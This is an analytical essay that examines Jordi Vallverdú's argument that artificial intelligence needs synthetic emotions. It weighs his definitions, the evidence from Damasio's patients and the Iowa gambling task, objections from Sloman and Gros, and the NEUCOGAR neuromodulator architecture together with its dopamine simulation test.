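# Jordi Vallverdú's argument that artificial intelligence needs emotions

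## What Vallverdú claims and what he means by synthetic emotion

Jordi Vallverdú is a philosopher of science and computing at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. He argues that emotions are a functional part of cognition, and that anyone who wants to build a generally intelligent machine should give it some artificial counterpart of them. According to ICREA's profile *Jordi Vallverdú Segura*, he received his doctorate from the same university in 2002. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, admitted him to its Acadèmia programme in 2019. According to his Coursera biography, he is the founder and editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions*.

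Vallverdú wrote most of the relevant work with co-authors. In 2008 he and David Casacuberta, a colleague in Barcelona, described emotions as alarm systems, and they were soon building computer simulations based on that idea. Casacuberta and Vallverdú (2010) gave their fullest philosophical account of what emotions are and why machines should have them in *Emociones sintéticas* ("Synthetic emotions"). Around 2015 Vallverdú turned to designs modelled on brain chemistry, working with the computer scientist Max Talanov and others. He also published several short pieces for a wider public from 2017 to 2021. Most recently, in *Disembodied Meaning?*, Vallverdú and Redondo (2025) wrote about language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text.

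### Three claims of different strength

"Machines need emotions" can mean several things, and Vallverdú and his co-authors move between them, sometimes within one paper.

The most modest reading is that emotions make machines easier for people to work with. This interaction claim belongs to affective computing, the engineering of machines that recognise, express or respond to human emotions, and it takes up much of *Emociones sintéticas*. A teaching program that answers "wrong, try again" for the eighteenth time loses its pupil, so it should detect the frustration and try something else. Casacuberta and Vallverdú also rely on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people rate a computer course more kindly when they evaluate it on the machine that taught them than on a different one, because they are being polite to the computer. Vallverdú's work with the engineer Gabriele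 Trovato, which he summarised in UABDivulga's *New Friends 4.0, emotional affordances for human-robot interaction* (2017), also mostly concerns interaction, in particular how a robot's body and expressions affect the way people respond to it.

For these purposes, the machine does not need to have emotions. Kismet, a robot face that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT from the late 1990s, moved its ears, eyes, lips and brows in ways that engaged people. Casacuberta and Vallverdú say that Kismet only simulates emotions, but that people get on better with it even so.

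A stronger claim is that emotions improve the machine's own cognition, even when it isn't interacting with a human. Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues (2016) make this case most fully in *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems*. A cognitive architecture is a design for the fixed structure within which an artificial mind perceives, remembers and decides. Theirs, NEUCOGAR, imitates the chemicals that adjust activity across the brain. They intend the emotional structure to be the cognitive structure, rather than a module added to an otherwise unemotional program. They disclaim any special interest in human-robot interaction and write that their motive is "the real necessity of creating better autonomous systems". Here they treat emotions as necessary only for *better* systems, a claim about performance that an engineer can test by building a system with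 the emotional part and without it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) take up the same question in *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the field. They distinguish recognising and imitating emotions from having internal emotion-like states, and ask whether AI would benefit from having such states.

Casacuberta and Vallverdú also claim that intelligence is impossible without emotion. "There is no intelligence without motivation, and no motivation without emotion," they write in 2010. This necessity claim has a different logic, because a single intelligent machine without emotions would refute it, while no number of successful emotional machines would prove it. They dismiss one obvious candidate for a counterexample, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, on the grounds that it is unbeatable at chess but not intelligent in the broad sense of the word. That restriction is fair, but they still need to explain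 the broad sense without making emotion part of it.

They do not keep to the strong claim for long. In the opening pages of the same paper they call emotion an unavoidable part of modelling intelligent behaviour that allows interaction with human beings, which is a stronger wording of the interaction claim. In the conclusion they again speak of the need for synthetic emotions "for a better interaction". Vallverdú's titles are also bolder than his texts. In the abstract of *Why Robots Must Have Synthetic Emotions?*, written for a conference panel in Gothenburg, Vallverdú (2017) asks only whether emotions *should* be a fundamental part of artificial cognitive systems. He writes that emotional mechanisms shape all human experience and reasoning and "could" affect or help robotic reasoning, and he leaves the rest to a discussion with an anthropologist and two robotics researchers. The abstract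 is useful mainly because it explicitly separates what emotional skills might do for human-robot interaction from what they might do inside the robot.

### Emotion, proto-emotion and synthetic emotion

Casacuberta and Vallverdú define emotions as central psychological processes that readjust our goals and plans based on our own system of values. Their definition rests on a picture of the mind as a ranked list of goals, each with its own plans. Survival and reproduction are at the top, keeping one's body intact or having a good job is lower, and washing the car at the weekend and buying the new Arcade Fire record are near the bottom. The top goals are mostly inactive because nothing threatens them on an ordinary day.

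Now suppose a pedestrian is crossing the street to buy that record when a distracted driver runs a red light and comes straight at them. Fear replaces the goal of buying the record with the goal of surviving, and the pedestrian, full of adrenaline, jumps. This differs from a reflex, such as shutting the eyes against a bright light, which happens whatever the person is planning and doesn't change those plans. It also differs from a deliberate decision, such as when a diner who wants chocolate and cream remembers the doctor's orders and asks for an orange.

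The diner is a harder case than Casacuberta and Vallverdú acknowledge. He too has given up a plan for a more important goal, so reordering alone cannot separate emotion from deliberation. Two further conditions distinguish them. Part of the response must be automatic, like ducking or making a frightened face. Fear may also prompt someone to phone the police afterwards, but the call is not part of the fear. A sensation must also accompany the response, so if two people run from a danger, one in panic and the other perfectly calm, only the first is afraid.

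The two philosophers developed the machine versions of these ideas in simulations they were building in the same years. They reduced the basic emotions to two, pain and pleasure, and treated each as just a negative or positive input that regulates what the system does next. Such an input is a proto-emotion, which means it has some of the core properties of an animal's emotion but lacks others. A synthetic emotion is an internal state of a machine that regulates its activity the way emotions regulate an animal's.

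Vallverdú and Casacuberta have defined synthetic emotion in two ways that do not quite match. The looser definition describes a hard-wired, self-regulating system that reacts to inputs from inside or outside the machine. The stricter one describes a state that shares *all* the core properties of biological emotions and has equivalent effects on behaviour. If sensation is a core property, as they held in 2010, only machines that feel can meet the stricter definition, while a fairly simple controller could meet the looser one. The looser definition is more useful because it lets us ask whether a machine has synthetic emotions without first settling whether it feels anything.

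Designers can build such states top-down or bottom-up. Top-down design starts from high-level symbols and rules, as in Douglas Lenat's CYC, an enormous database of general knowledge that includes facts about emotions. Bottom-up design starts from simple reactive mechanisms and adds complexity, as Rodney Brooks did with his robots. Casacuberta and Vallverdú favour the bottom-up approach for emotions. A fly dodging a swatter has an alarm and a response to it, which is enough to keep it alive. They therefore argue that designers should build in pain, pleasure, attraction and aversion first, then add subtler states in layers.

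### Does a synthetic emotion have to involve feeling?

*Emociones sintéticas* gives two answers to whether a machine must actually feel emotions. For practical systems, which use emotions to communicate or do a job, Casacuberta and Vallverdú call it totally irrelevant whether the computer feels anything. They add that anyone who wants a machine that genuinely feels must first solve some thorny problems about consciousness. In the conclusion, however, they say that mere simulation is insufficient and call for artificial systems that have pain or pleasure. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who points out that a simulated storm is not a storm and doesn't leave the computer wet.

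The two answers are partly compatible, because the first is about applications and the second is about theory, and they think simulated emotions add very little to theory. That still leaves the question of what the simulation lacks.

Emotion, as Casacuberta and Vallverdú define it, is mostly unlike a storm. A storm is a storm because of what wind and water do to things, and a program that computes air pressures does none of it. But a program that adds two numbers has really added them, and Deep Blue really beat Garry Kasparov. If fear is whatever readjusts goals and plans when survival is at stake, then a controller that abandons a delivery robot's errand and steers the robot out of the path of a car has done the readjusting, and the definition requires nothing more. The storm comparison does hold for other kinds of program. Software that predicts when pedestrians will take fright models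 fear as a forecast models a storm, and nothing the software itself does depends on being afraid.

David Chalmers gives the general version of this reply in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He argues that having a mind depends on a pattern of causal organisation, and that a computation can specify such a pattern, so the right computation is enough for a mind. I think Casacuberta and Vallverdú need this reply because they count sensation as part of emotion. A critic can answer that feeling may be more like heat than like chess, since a simulated furnace doesn't warm a real house. Perhaps we are tempted to treat feeling differently from heat only because nobody can observe a feeling except whoever has it.

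It would also make the storm example unnecessary, because they would have to show by other means that feeling is like heat, which would bring back the problems about consciousness that they set aside. It is also unclear what felt pain would add to their project. They want a controllable, easily observed model of how emotion leads to action, and in such a model a feeling could be observed only as a change in the machine's regulation.

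Defining emotion by its role risks counting too many things as emotions. A laptop that halts a backup when its battery runs low has automatically reordered its tasks by a built-in ranking, so it might count as frightened. Casacuberta and Vallverdú's one possible reply is their requirement that the values be the creature's *own*, but they do not develop it.

Borotschnig (2025) sets a stricter standard in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*. In this model, unmet needs produce one set of emotional signals, and memories of similar past situations produce another. The second set reaches the controller as a hunch, without the details of the remembered episode. The system merges the two sets, picks a broad policy such as "approach" or "flee", turns the policy into a concrete action, evaluates the result and stores the episode with an emotional tag for next time. Neither the laptop nor a variable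 that a programmer has named "fear" meets this standard.

Borotschnig calls the design "experientially inert" and describes such agents as affective zombies, which act as if they felt something but feel nothing. The reason given is that the design leaves out features that major theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system, or representations of the system's own internal states. Borotschnig accepts that this isn't proof, since nobody has a working test for consciousness. The model does show that one can specify the regulating role of emotion in detail without mentioning feeling. The distinction matters to the call for machines with pain, because Borotschnig holds that a system has moral standing only if emotion and consciousness occur together, so people could wrong a machine that felt pain. The ethical worries that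 Casacuberta and Vallverdú raise in their conclusion are about the privacy and discomfort of human users.

A different route to emotion without feeling runs through judgment. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, attacks what he calls the naïve argument: emotions require the capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, so machines cannot have emotions. His counterexample is anger. With years of meditation and breathing practice, a person can bring down both the feeling of anger and the tension in the body while still holding that someone has done them harm. Such a person is still angry, Vaidya maintains, so neither the feeling nor the bodily state is essential to anger. The judgment is, and a machine with general intelligence could make it. (He does not extend this to rage, which he thinks does need the feeling.)

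An opponent will say that after the breathing exercises, the person still believes a wrong was done but is no longer angry. Vaidya's view implies that anger can exist without feeling, which he welcomes, and he points out that the calm person still has a reason to act later. But the belief alone would also give the person that reason.

Even if Vaidya is right, his view gives Vallverdú only limited support. It implies that someone who is terrified on a bridge they know to be safe has the feelings typical of fear but not fear itself, because they don't judge that they are in danger. For Casacuberta and Vallverdú, if that person turns back in terror, it is a very clear case of fear, because a plan has been overturned automatically, with the matching sensation. Judgment also doesn't help explain pain and pleasure, the states from which they want to build all the others. Vaidya himself notes Saul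 Kripke's argument that the essence of pain lies in how it feels.

Vallverdú has since become warier of claims that machines have emotions. In *Anthropomorphic Transfer to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says plainly that no existing machine has them. People see a robot frown and close its mouth and conclude that it is angry, he writes, much as they suppose that the sky is angry when it rains or that their turtle understands them. In 2010, he and Casacuberta had treated the same habit as an opportunity for designers, noting that a schematic face prompts it better than a realistic one. The habit can be both useful and misleading, so the evidence for the interaction claim, which is all about how people react, doesn't show what goes on inside the machine.

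Vallverdú's plain no is less consistent with UABDivulga's *Scared computers?* (2019), in which he wrote that simulated brain chemicals would give machines mechanisms "really related to the ability to have emotions". A mechanism can be related to an ability without providing it, so the two statements may be compatible. But in 2021 he offers no criterion for what the machines lack. If the criterion is feeling, nobody knows how to check for it. If it is the regulating role, the answer depends on how much of that role a given system fills, which researchers can investigate. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system might need a representation of fear just to follow a novel, so finding one doesn't show that the system is afraid.

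In 2021 Vallverdú also complained that people overestimate the benefits of building emotional machines, which is relevant to the performance claim. Drawing on a 2019 paper he wrote with Valentina Franzoni and Alfredo Milani, he said those benefits are "not entirely clear", especially while AI is so immature. In 2016 he and his colleagues had called emotional architecture a real necessity.

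## The argument that intelligence needs motivation and motivation needs emotion

The claim that intelligence is impossible without emotion rests on one short argument in *Emociones sintéticas*. Casacuberta and Vallverdú's evidence for it comes from people, while their conclusion also covers machines, so the argument needs a premise that they leave unstated. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Human beings cannot be intelligent without motivation.
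2. Human beings cannot have motivation without emotion.
3. So human beings cannot be intelligent without emotion.
4. Whatever intelligence requires in human beings, it also requires in machines.
5. So a machine cannot be intelligent without emotion.

Casacuberta and Vallverdú say that without motivation, nobody would make decisions, solve problems or think rationally. This is easy to accept if having motivation just means that some outcomes matter more to the agent than others. The claims that motivation needs emotion and that the argument applies to machines are much more contentious.

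Casacuberta and Vallverdú give the example of someone planning an evening at the theatre, who has to choose between driving and taking the train. The person knows the timetable, and also knows that parking near the theatre is hard, that traffic backs up on the way into the city, and that the metro involves a change of line and a ten-minute walk. On the traditional picture of rational choice, the brain applies formal rules to these facts and emotion plays no part. Casacuberta and Vallverdú reply that each fact carries a feeling. The thought of parking brings back the stress of a twenty-minute search for a space, the metro brings back tiredness and boredom, and the play brings back the pleasure of the company's last performance. These feelings make the person more or less motivated to choose each option. The person decides to go out, and takes the train because it is less unpleasant than the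 car. Without emotions, they write, none of these decisions would have been possible.

A route planner that adds penalty points for each minute of walking, waiting or looking for parking would also choose the train. Something has to weigh the options, and in people feelings may well do it, but the example gives no reason to think that only feelings could.

It also fits badly with what they say elsewhere in the paper. They define emotion as something that overturns a person's plans, and mild boredom at the thought of the metro doesn't do that. Their diner who settles for an orange was supposed to illustrate a rational decision as opposed to an emotional one. If he decides without emotion, he is a counterexample to their premise. If a faint dread of the doctor moved him, then they are using "emotion" far more broadly than they defined it.

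### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

Casacuberta and Vallverdú treat the role of emotion in rational decisions as proven, relying mostly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One of them, an office worker, would start a letter, get up after two minutes to tidy the filing cabinet, make a phone call, begin a report, drop it before the end of the first page and go back to the letter. Casacuberta and Vallverdú conclude that he had no emotion, therefore no motivation, and therefore no way to decide what was relevant.

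Damasio's own explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the body reacts, or the brain simulates how the body would react, and this reaction marks the option as good or bad based on past experience. The person can then quickly discard the bad options and reason about the few that remain. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region above the eye sockets, supposedly lack these markers.

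*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, later known as the Iowa gambling task, to measure the problem in the laboratory. Each player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B earn $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D earn $500 and cost $250, for a net gain of $250. The researchers asked players with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track, and even they couldn't calculate the net figures as they played.

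Six patients with ventromedial damage played, along with 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Both comparison groups tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while the six patients kept going back to A and B. The best known of the six, E.V.R., had an intact memory and perfect scores on a standard test of flexible sorting. Yet he played just as badly on three retests, the third six months after the second, while healthy players improved with repetition.

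This first experiment did not measure emotion. To explain the results, Bechara and colleagues suggested that the patients might be unable to hold future outcomes in mind for long enough, or might hold them in mind without attaching value to them. Preliminary results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

Stronger support came from experiments that recorded skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to sweat more before they took a card from a bad deck, but the patients did not. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group tested ten healthy players and six patients. They reported that the healthy players sweated and chose well before they could say which decks were risky, while the three patients who worked out which decks were risky still chose badly.

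### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. The group had interrupted the game to ask people to say all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland gave one group of 20 students the original questions and asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one. Players given the detailed questions showed knowledge of the best decks at least as early as they began choosing them, and their answers showed it more reliably than their choices did. So their good choices don't require an unconscious bodily signal, and the sweating could be an effect of what they already knew.

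They also had a different explanation for the patients' poor play. The original game uses a fixed card order that makes the bad decks look good at first. One of them pays $100 nine times in a row before a loss of $1,250. The patients may learn to choose these decks and then be unable to break the habit. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players.

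Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis was about emotional signals, conscious or not. They asked why patients who knew which decks were bad still chose them, and why, if knowledge made the healthy players sweat, it did not make these patients sweat. They also argued that abandoning a habit needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is emotional.

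Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region sends signals to the centres that control bodily reactions and, by a separate route, directly to the striatum, which helps select actions. An injury could cut both routes. Damage to the relevant parts of the striatum also makes it hard to abandon a habit, which suggests that the stop signal does not have to pass through the body. They argued that no existing evidence required somatic markers, but did not claim to have disproved them.

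The reply about the stop signal is the part of this exchange most relevant to Vallverdú's argument. Casacuberta and Vallverdú define emotion by its power to change plans, and a signal that makes someone give up a deck that has stopped paying fits that definition. But this would mean that people need emotion to change course, which is a much weaker claim than that they need it to be motivated at all.

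Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, reviewed evidence on whether the bodily signals cause good decisions, including studies of people who receive less feedback from their bodies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a condition that abolishes many automatic bodily reactions, did better at the gambling task than healthy players. Patients with severed spinal cords showed no deficit. Conversely, one patient with frontal damage failed the task even though the patient's emotional responses seemed largely intact. In another experiment, researchers gave the good decks the larger wins and losses. Healthy players then sweated more before choosing from those decks, so the sweating may track the size of the stakes.

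Defenders can explain away most of these results. Some bodily feedback always survives, such as hormones or signals from the face, and the brain may simulate whatever is missing. Dunn and colleagues allowed for this but pointed out that it made the hypothesis nearly impossible to test. Four years before Casacuberta and Vallverdú's paper appeared, they concluded that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable.

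Even if Damasio is entirely right, the patients do not show motivation disappearing along with emotion. They wanted to win. They avoided a deck for a while after it cost them a lot of money, and they sweated after wins and losses as healthy players did, but they lacked the reaction healthy players had before a risky choice. Even the distracted office worker seems to have had too many short-lived motives rather than none. At most, these cases support the claim that emotion helps people decide well. Bechara and colleagues add that emotion sometimes makes decisions worse, since in certain tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people.

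### Sloman's objection

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, has a more basic objection to the inference from brain damage. He had been writing about Damasio since at least *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998), which compares theories like Damasio's with the engineering requirements for a mind. In *Damasio's Error*, Sloman (2009) points out that damage to a car's battery stops the horn from working and the car from starting, but it would be silly to conclude that a car needs a working horn to start. Similarly, if damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and judgement, the two may depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

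To rule this out, a researcher would need to find cases where emotion or judgement is impaired without the other, just as a mechanic could disconnect the horn and see whether the engine still starts. The patient who failed the task with emotions largely intact shows that judgement can fail for other reasons. That is compatible with Damasio, who doesn't say that emotion is sufficient for good judgement. The patients with autonomic failure come closer to the mechanic's test, because they lost many bodily reactions and still chose well, but they had not lost all emotion.

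Sloman accepts that Damasio also has a theory of how emotion guides choice, and that the conclusion could be true even though the inference is invalid. But he thinks people can obviously learn to settle conflicts between their motives calmly, or even coldly, by relying on preferences or on principles they accept. Casacuberta and Vallverdú could answer that the calm person's preferences grew out of earlier emotions. Someone who has hated driving into the city for years may now choose the train without feeling anything. This may be true of people, but it does little to show that machines need emotions, since a designer could copy the finished preference without the emotions that produced it.

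The objection matters more because Sloman partly agrees with Vallverdú. Casacuberta and Vallverdú cite his 1981 paper with Monica Croucher when they say that researchers came to see a need for emotions in artificial systems. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) explains that he and Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt whatever it is doing. One is an alarm, a quick and rather stupid process that detects urgent trouble and reorganises the rest of the system. Any robot with such mechanisms *could* get into emotional states. But Sloman complains that many readers took the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions, when he and Croucher had said only that emotions can arise as a side effect of something that intelligence requires.

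Casacuberta and Vallverdú, who think of emotions as alarm systems, might reply that the alarm *is* the emotion. The disagreement would then be partly about words, since both sides would build the same robot. One difference would remain, because a robot may need an alarm that never goes off. In Sloman's account, a robot could work intelligently for its whole life without being in an emotional state, provided nothing urgent happened.

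### Can a programmed goal replace emotion?

Even if human motivation did depend on emotion, a machine might get its motivation some other way, such as from a goal written into its program or from a reward signal, which is a number that a learning system receives after it acts and learns to increase. If a delivery robot gains one point for each parcel it delivers and loses a hundred for each collision, then with enough training it will pursue deliveries and avoid cars. We can describe this behavior without mentioning fear of cars, yet the robot treats some outcomes as better than others, which is all that motivation had to mean for the first premise to be plausible.

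The best reply is that such a machine only pursues goals that someone else has chosen. Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, develops this reply in a set of slides, *Transhuman intelligences will be hyperemotional*. He distinguishes algorithmic problem solvers, such as Deep Blue, from machines that would plan for themselves and supply their own motives. Logic helps an agent reach its goals efficiently, Gros argues, but doesn't set them. This leaves the question of what would set the goals of a machine that plans for itself.

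The standard answer is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, which the machine then tries to maximise. Gros doubts that this can work over the long term, because it is unclear whether a suitable function exists, much of the relevant information is unknown, and time and computing power are scarce. An agent that chooses among ten actions a hundred times in a row has 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences to compare, before it allows for chance. Gros concludes that maximising long-term utility is not computable, and that emotion is the solution found in nature.

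In Gros's account, emotion works through neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how large groups of neurons respond. They carry no detailed information about the world, but they adjust thresholds and learning, and so shift the value of whole classes of action. Someone deciding whether to play the guitar or the violin compares the emotional values each has acquired over the years. A more intelligent agent has more options, so it needs a more elaborate way of weighing them. Gros therefore expects machines beyond human intelligence to be "hyperemotional", meaning that their emotions would be more sophisticated, not more intense.

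This reply has two gaps. The first is that it overlooks alternatives to exact calculation and emotion. A chess program can't examine every possible game, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting position is. A learning system can store an estimate of how much reward usually follows from a situation and use it when choosing. Such estimates do much of what Damasio wanted somatic markers to do, since they label options as good or bad from past experience and save the system from working everything out. Emotions are also approximations, and they don't find the best long-term plan either.

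The second gap comes from Gros's distinction between neutral and emotional neuromodulation. The slides classify hunger as neutral because it makes an animal respond more strongly to food, the animal eats, and the hunger stops. Anger is emotional because it produces a bodily reaction, and the person notices the mood and can then do something about it. But hunger is a clear case of motivation. If Gros is right to call it neutral, then a hungry animal has motivation without emotion, and the second premise is false. On this view, emotion adds the ability to notice one's motives and control them.

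That ability may well matter for a machine that has to revise its own goals, but it cannot be a condition of having goals at all. The fact that a programmer supplied a machine's goals doesn't disqualify them, since no living thing chose survival or reproduction as its goal either.

### A trivial thesis or an unsupported one

Casacuberta and Vallverdú have a quicker answer to the delivery robot example. A hundred-point penalty for a collision is a negative input that regulates what the robot does next, so it counts as a proto-emotion of pain, and the supposed counterexample supports the argument.

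If any signal that ranks outcomes counts as emotion, every counterexample would become a confirmation, and "no motivation without emotion" would mean little more than that an agent needs preferences to prefer things. Sloman calls the broad version of the claim vacuous. He traces the truism behind it to David Hume, who held that intelligent action requires motives and preferences, which can be established without brain scans or card games. The thesis would also not require engineers to change anything, because every system that learns from reward would already satisfy it.

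If "emotion" is defined more narrowly, the claim becomes informative but lacks support. In Sloman's narrow sense, an emotion is one process disrupting another, as when panic interferes with thinking. He denies that intelligence requires emotion in this sense, since such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. Casacuberta and Vallverdú could object that his example makes emotion look bad, whereas their own definition also covers useful interruptions, such as the pedestrian's fear of the oncoming car. But their definition also requires an automatic response and a sensation, so it excludes the diner's choice of an orange, probably the choice of the train, and most other everyday decisions. To establish that all motivation depends on emotion in this sense, they would have to show that these calm choices involve it despite appearances.

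They do say at one point that emotions can be unconscious, and that someone may act out of anger without realising it. This might let them find emotion behind every calm choice. But they also hold that a sensation always accompanies an emotion, and it is hard to see how an observer could check for a sensation the person doesn't notice. The gambling experiments are the most serious attempt to find such hidden signals, but Maia and McClelland showed that the players' conscious knowledge was enough to explain their choices.

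Sloman and Croucher's argument suggests a more modest premise that would avoid both problems. It is that an agent with limited time and computing power, in a world that changes quickly, needs some mechanism that can interrupt its current plan and put a more urgent goal first. A designer could test this by building a robot without the mechanism and observing how it copes in traffic, so the premise is not a truism. It also keeps much of what Casacuberta and Vallverdú say about fear. But it applies only to agents under that kind of pressure. A program that proves theorems, with nothing urgent to interrupt it, could do without the mechanism, so the premise cannot show that intelligence as such requires emotion.

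## Vallverdú's designs for emotional machines and what their tests showed

Vallverdú and Casacuberta had been building alarm mechanisms since 2008, beginning with a simulation called the Panic Room. It belongs to ambient intelligence, the design of rooms and buildings whose sensors and computers respond to what happens in them. The system is meant to detect dangerous events and react to them. It labels each sensor signal as positive or negative, which gives it simple versions of pleasure and fear. A label can trigger an automatic response, and it also changes how the system processes later signals.

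An ordinary smoke detector lacks this second effect because it compares every reading with the same threshold. In a room that works like the Panic Room, a burst of heat could make the system respond to a trace of smoke too faint to trigger it otherwise. Similarly, people who hear a noise downstairs at night listen more closely for the next one.

The first version of TPR was a Python program. Vallverdú and Casacuberta (2009) describe its successor, TPR 2.0, in *Modelling Hardwired Synthetic Emotions*. TPR 2.0 has a better visual display and a database that records and recalls the paths taken through the simulation. It also has a small memory, which they present as a step from fixed reactions towards learning from experience.

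They call the results of the first version successful and "interesting". The simulated room that detects danger shows that two labels are enough to run an alarm, but not that they improve it. Showing an improvement would require comparing the alarm with a fixed-threshold detector and counting the missed dangers and false alarms for each.

A later simulation, the Game of Emotions, used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, to study how complex emotions might develop from the two basic ones. Vallverdú and his co-authors came to think that positive and negative inputs alone could not explain emotions such as guilt or pride. His next designs started from brain chemistry, which offered a larger set of emotions.

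### Emotion without an emotion module

Vallverdú and colleagues designed their 2016 architecture, NEUCOGAR, without a separate emotion module. In an animal, a change in dopamine affects neurons involved in perception, memory and planning. Simulated neuromodulators in NEUCOGAR would likewise change how the whole computer runs.

They matched chemicals to emotions using the cube of emotion, which Hugo Lövheim proposed in 2012. Its three axes are the levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). Each level can be low or high, which gives eight corners, and Lövheim put one of the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's eight basic emotions at each. Most of the emotions have a double name, for their mild and intense forms. *Exploring extensions of neurotransmitter-based emotion models* (Pinheiro, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which uses the cube to give emotions to video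 game characters, lists the corners as follows.

| Serotonin and dopamine | With low noradrenaline | With high noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Shame or humiliation | Distress or anguish |
| Only dopamine high | Fear or terror | Anger or rage |
| Only serotonin high | Contempt or disgust | Surprise |
| Both high | Enjoyment or joy | Interest or excitement |

Vallverdú and colleagues then linked the three chemicals to five properties of an ordinary computer.

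| Property | What it measures | Effect of the neuromodulators |
|---|---|---|
| Computing utilisation | How busy the processors are on average | Dopamine and serotonin raise it |
| Computing distribution | How unevenly the processors share the work | Noradrenaline concentrates computing power on the current activity |
| Memory distribution | How unevenly the processors share the memory | Noradrenaline affects it, as a regulator of attention |
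| Storage volume | How much data the system uses and keeps | Dopamine raises it; in one of the paper's two lists, so does serotonin |
| Storage bandwidth | How many connections link the processing and data nodes | Serotonin raises it |

None of these properties is a goal or a plan. In 2010 Casacuberta and Vallverdú had defined emotion by its power to readjust goals and plans, but a computer can double its processor use without changing what it is doing. Vallverdú and colleagues accept that the mapping is "clearly not sufficient" and say that further algorithms would have to monitor processor activity and memory, use them to track the simulated chemical levels, and react accordingly. But if those algorithms determine how the machine responds to its fear, they look rather like the separate module that NEUCOGAR was supposed to avoid.

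They also hope that synthetic neurotransmitters will help a system switch between kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and induction, which would give emotion a substantial role in thinking. But they offer no rule for which chemical state should favour which kind of reasoning.

### What the mapping implies about fear

Fear is at the corner with high dopamine and low levels of the other two chemicals. High dopamine should make the processors busier, although low serotonin has the opposite effect. High dopamine should also help the machine remember what frightened it. This is useful because an animal that forgets a predator may not survive the next encounter.

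The rest of the profile for fear is odd, because low noradrenaline means the machine does not concentrate its computing power or memory on the immediate problem, and low serotonin means its nodes have few connections. A frightened delivery robot with a car coming towards it would keep dividing its resources among all its jobs, including planning tomorrow's route. An angry robot would cope better, because anger differs from fear in the cube only by having high noradrenaline.

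Lövheim associates noradrenaline with vigilance as well as attention, so the frightened robot would be short of both. This weakens a possible defence of the profile, that a frightened animal should watch its whole surroundings and not fix on one thing. In a passage that Vallverdú and colleagues quote, Lövheim also links noradrenaline to the fight-or-flight response, stress and anxiety, which makes a low level at the fear corner hard to understand.

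A rival model in *Emotion Induced Monoamine Neuromodulator Release Affects Functional Neurological Disorders* (2021) places fear differently from NEUCOGAR, treating fear and anger as twin emotions that both come from noradrenaline. When wolves attack an ox, noradrenaline rises in all the animals, and the ox runs while the wolves fight. Under this model, NEUCOGAR's frightened robot would concentrate on the car.

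Lövheim also has to explain why fear involves high dopamine, since researchers usually associate dopamine with reward. According to Pinheiro and colleagues, he argues that fear can reinforce habits too, such as avoiding a dangerous place. He also accepts that the three chemicals probably interact in more complex ways than three independent axes suggest.

The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Monoamine Neurotransmitters Control Basic Emotions and Affect Major Depressive Disorders* (2022) supports a link between these chemicals and basic emotions but calls the findings about their effects "quite mixed". An engineer who copies the cube is therefore relying on a disputed hypothesis about the brain.

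### The dopamine test

Vallverdú and colleagues tested the dopamine axis in NEST, a program that simulates neurons communicating by brief pulses. They modelled the nigrostriatal pathway, a circuit involved in movement. The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, excites the motor cortex, while another group of cells inhibits the thalamus. One route through the circuit weakens this inhibition and a second strengthens it. Dopamine favours the first route.

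The simulation covered 1,000 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds the researchers triggered a dopamine release, and activity in the thalamus and the motor cortex rose until about 550 milliseconds. They interpreted the extra spikes as greater use of computing power and the resulting changes in connections between neurons as more persistent data storage. They concluded that the test showed their approach was sound along this one axis.

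The result shows that the simulated circuit behaves as expected. Vallverdú and his colleagues had wired it so that dopamine would reduce the inhibition of the thalamus and so increase activity there. The test checked their model of the pathway, and they could have passed it without any theory of emotion.

The step from spikes to computing power is also weak. More spikes give the host computer more events to process, so its workload may well rise. But a heavier workload doesn't mean better thinking, since a badly written web page can also make a computer work hard.

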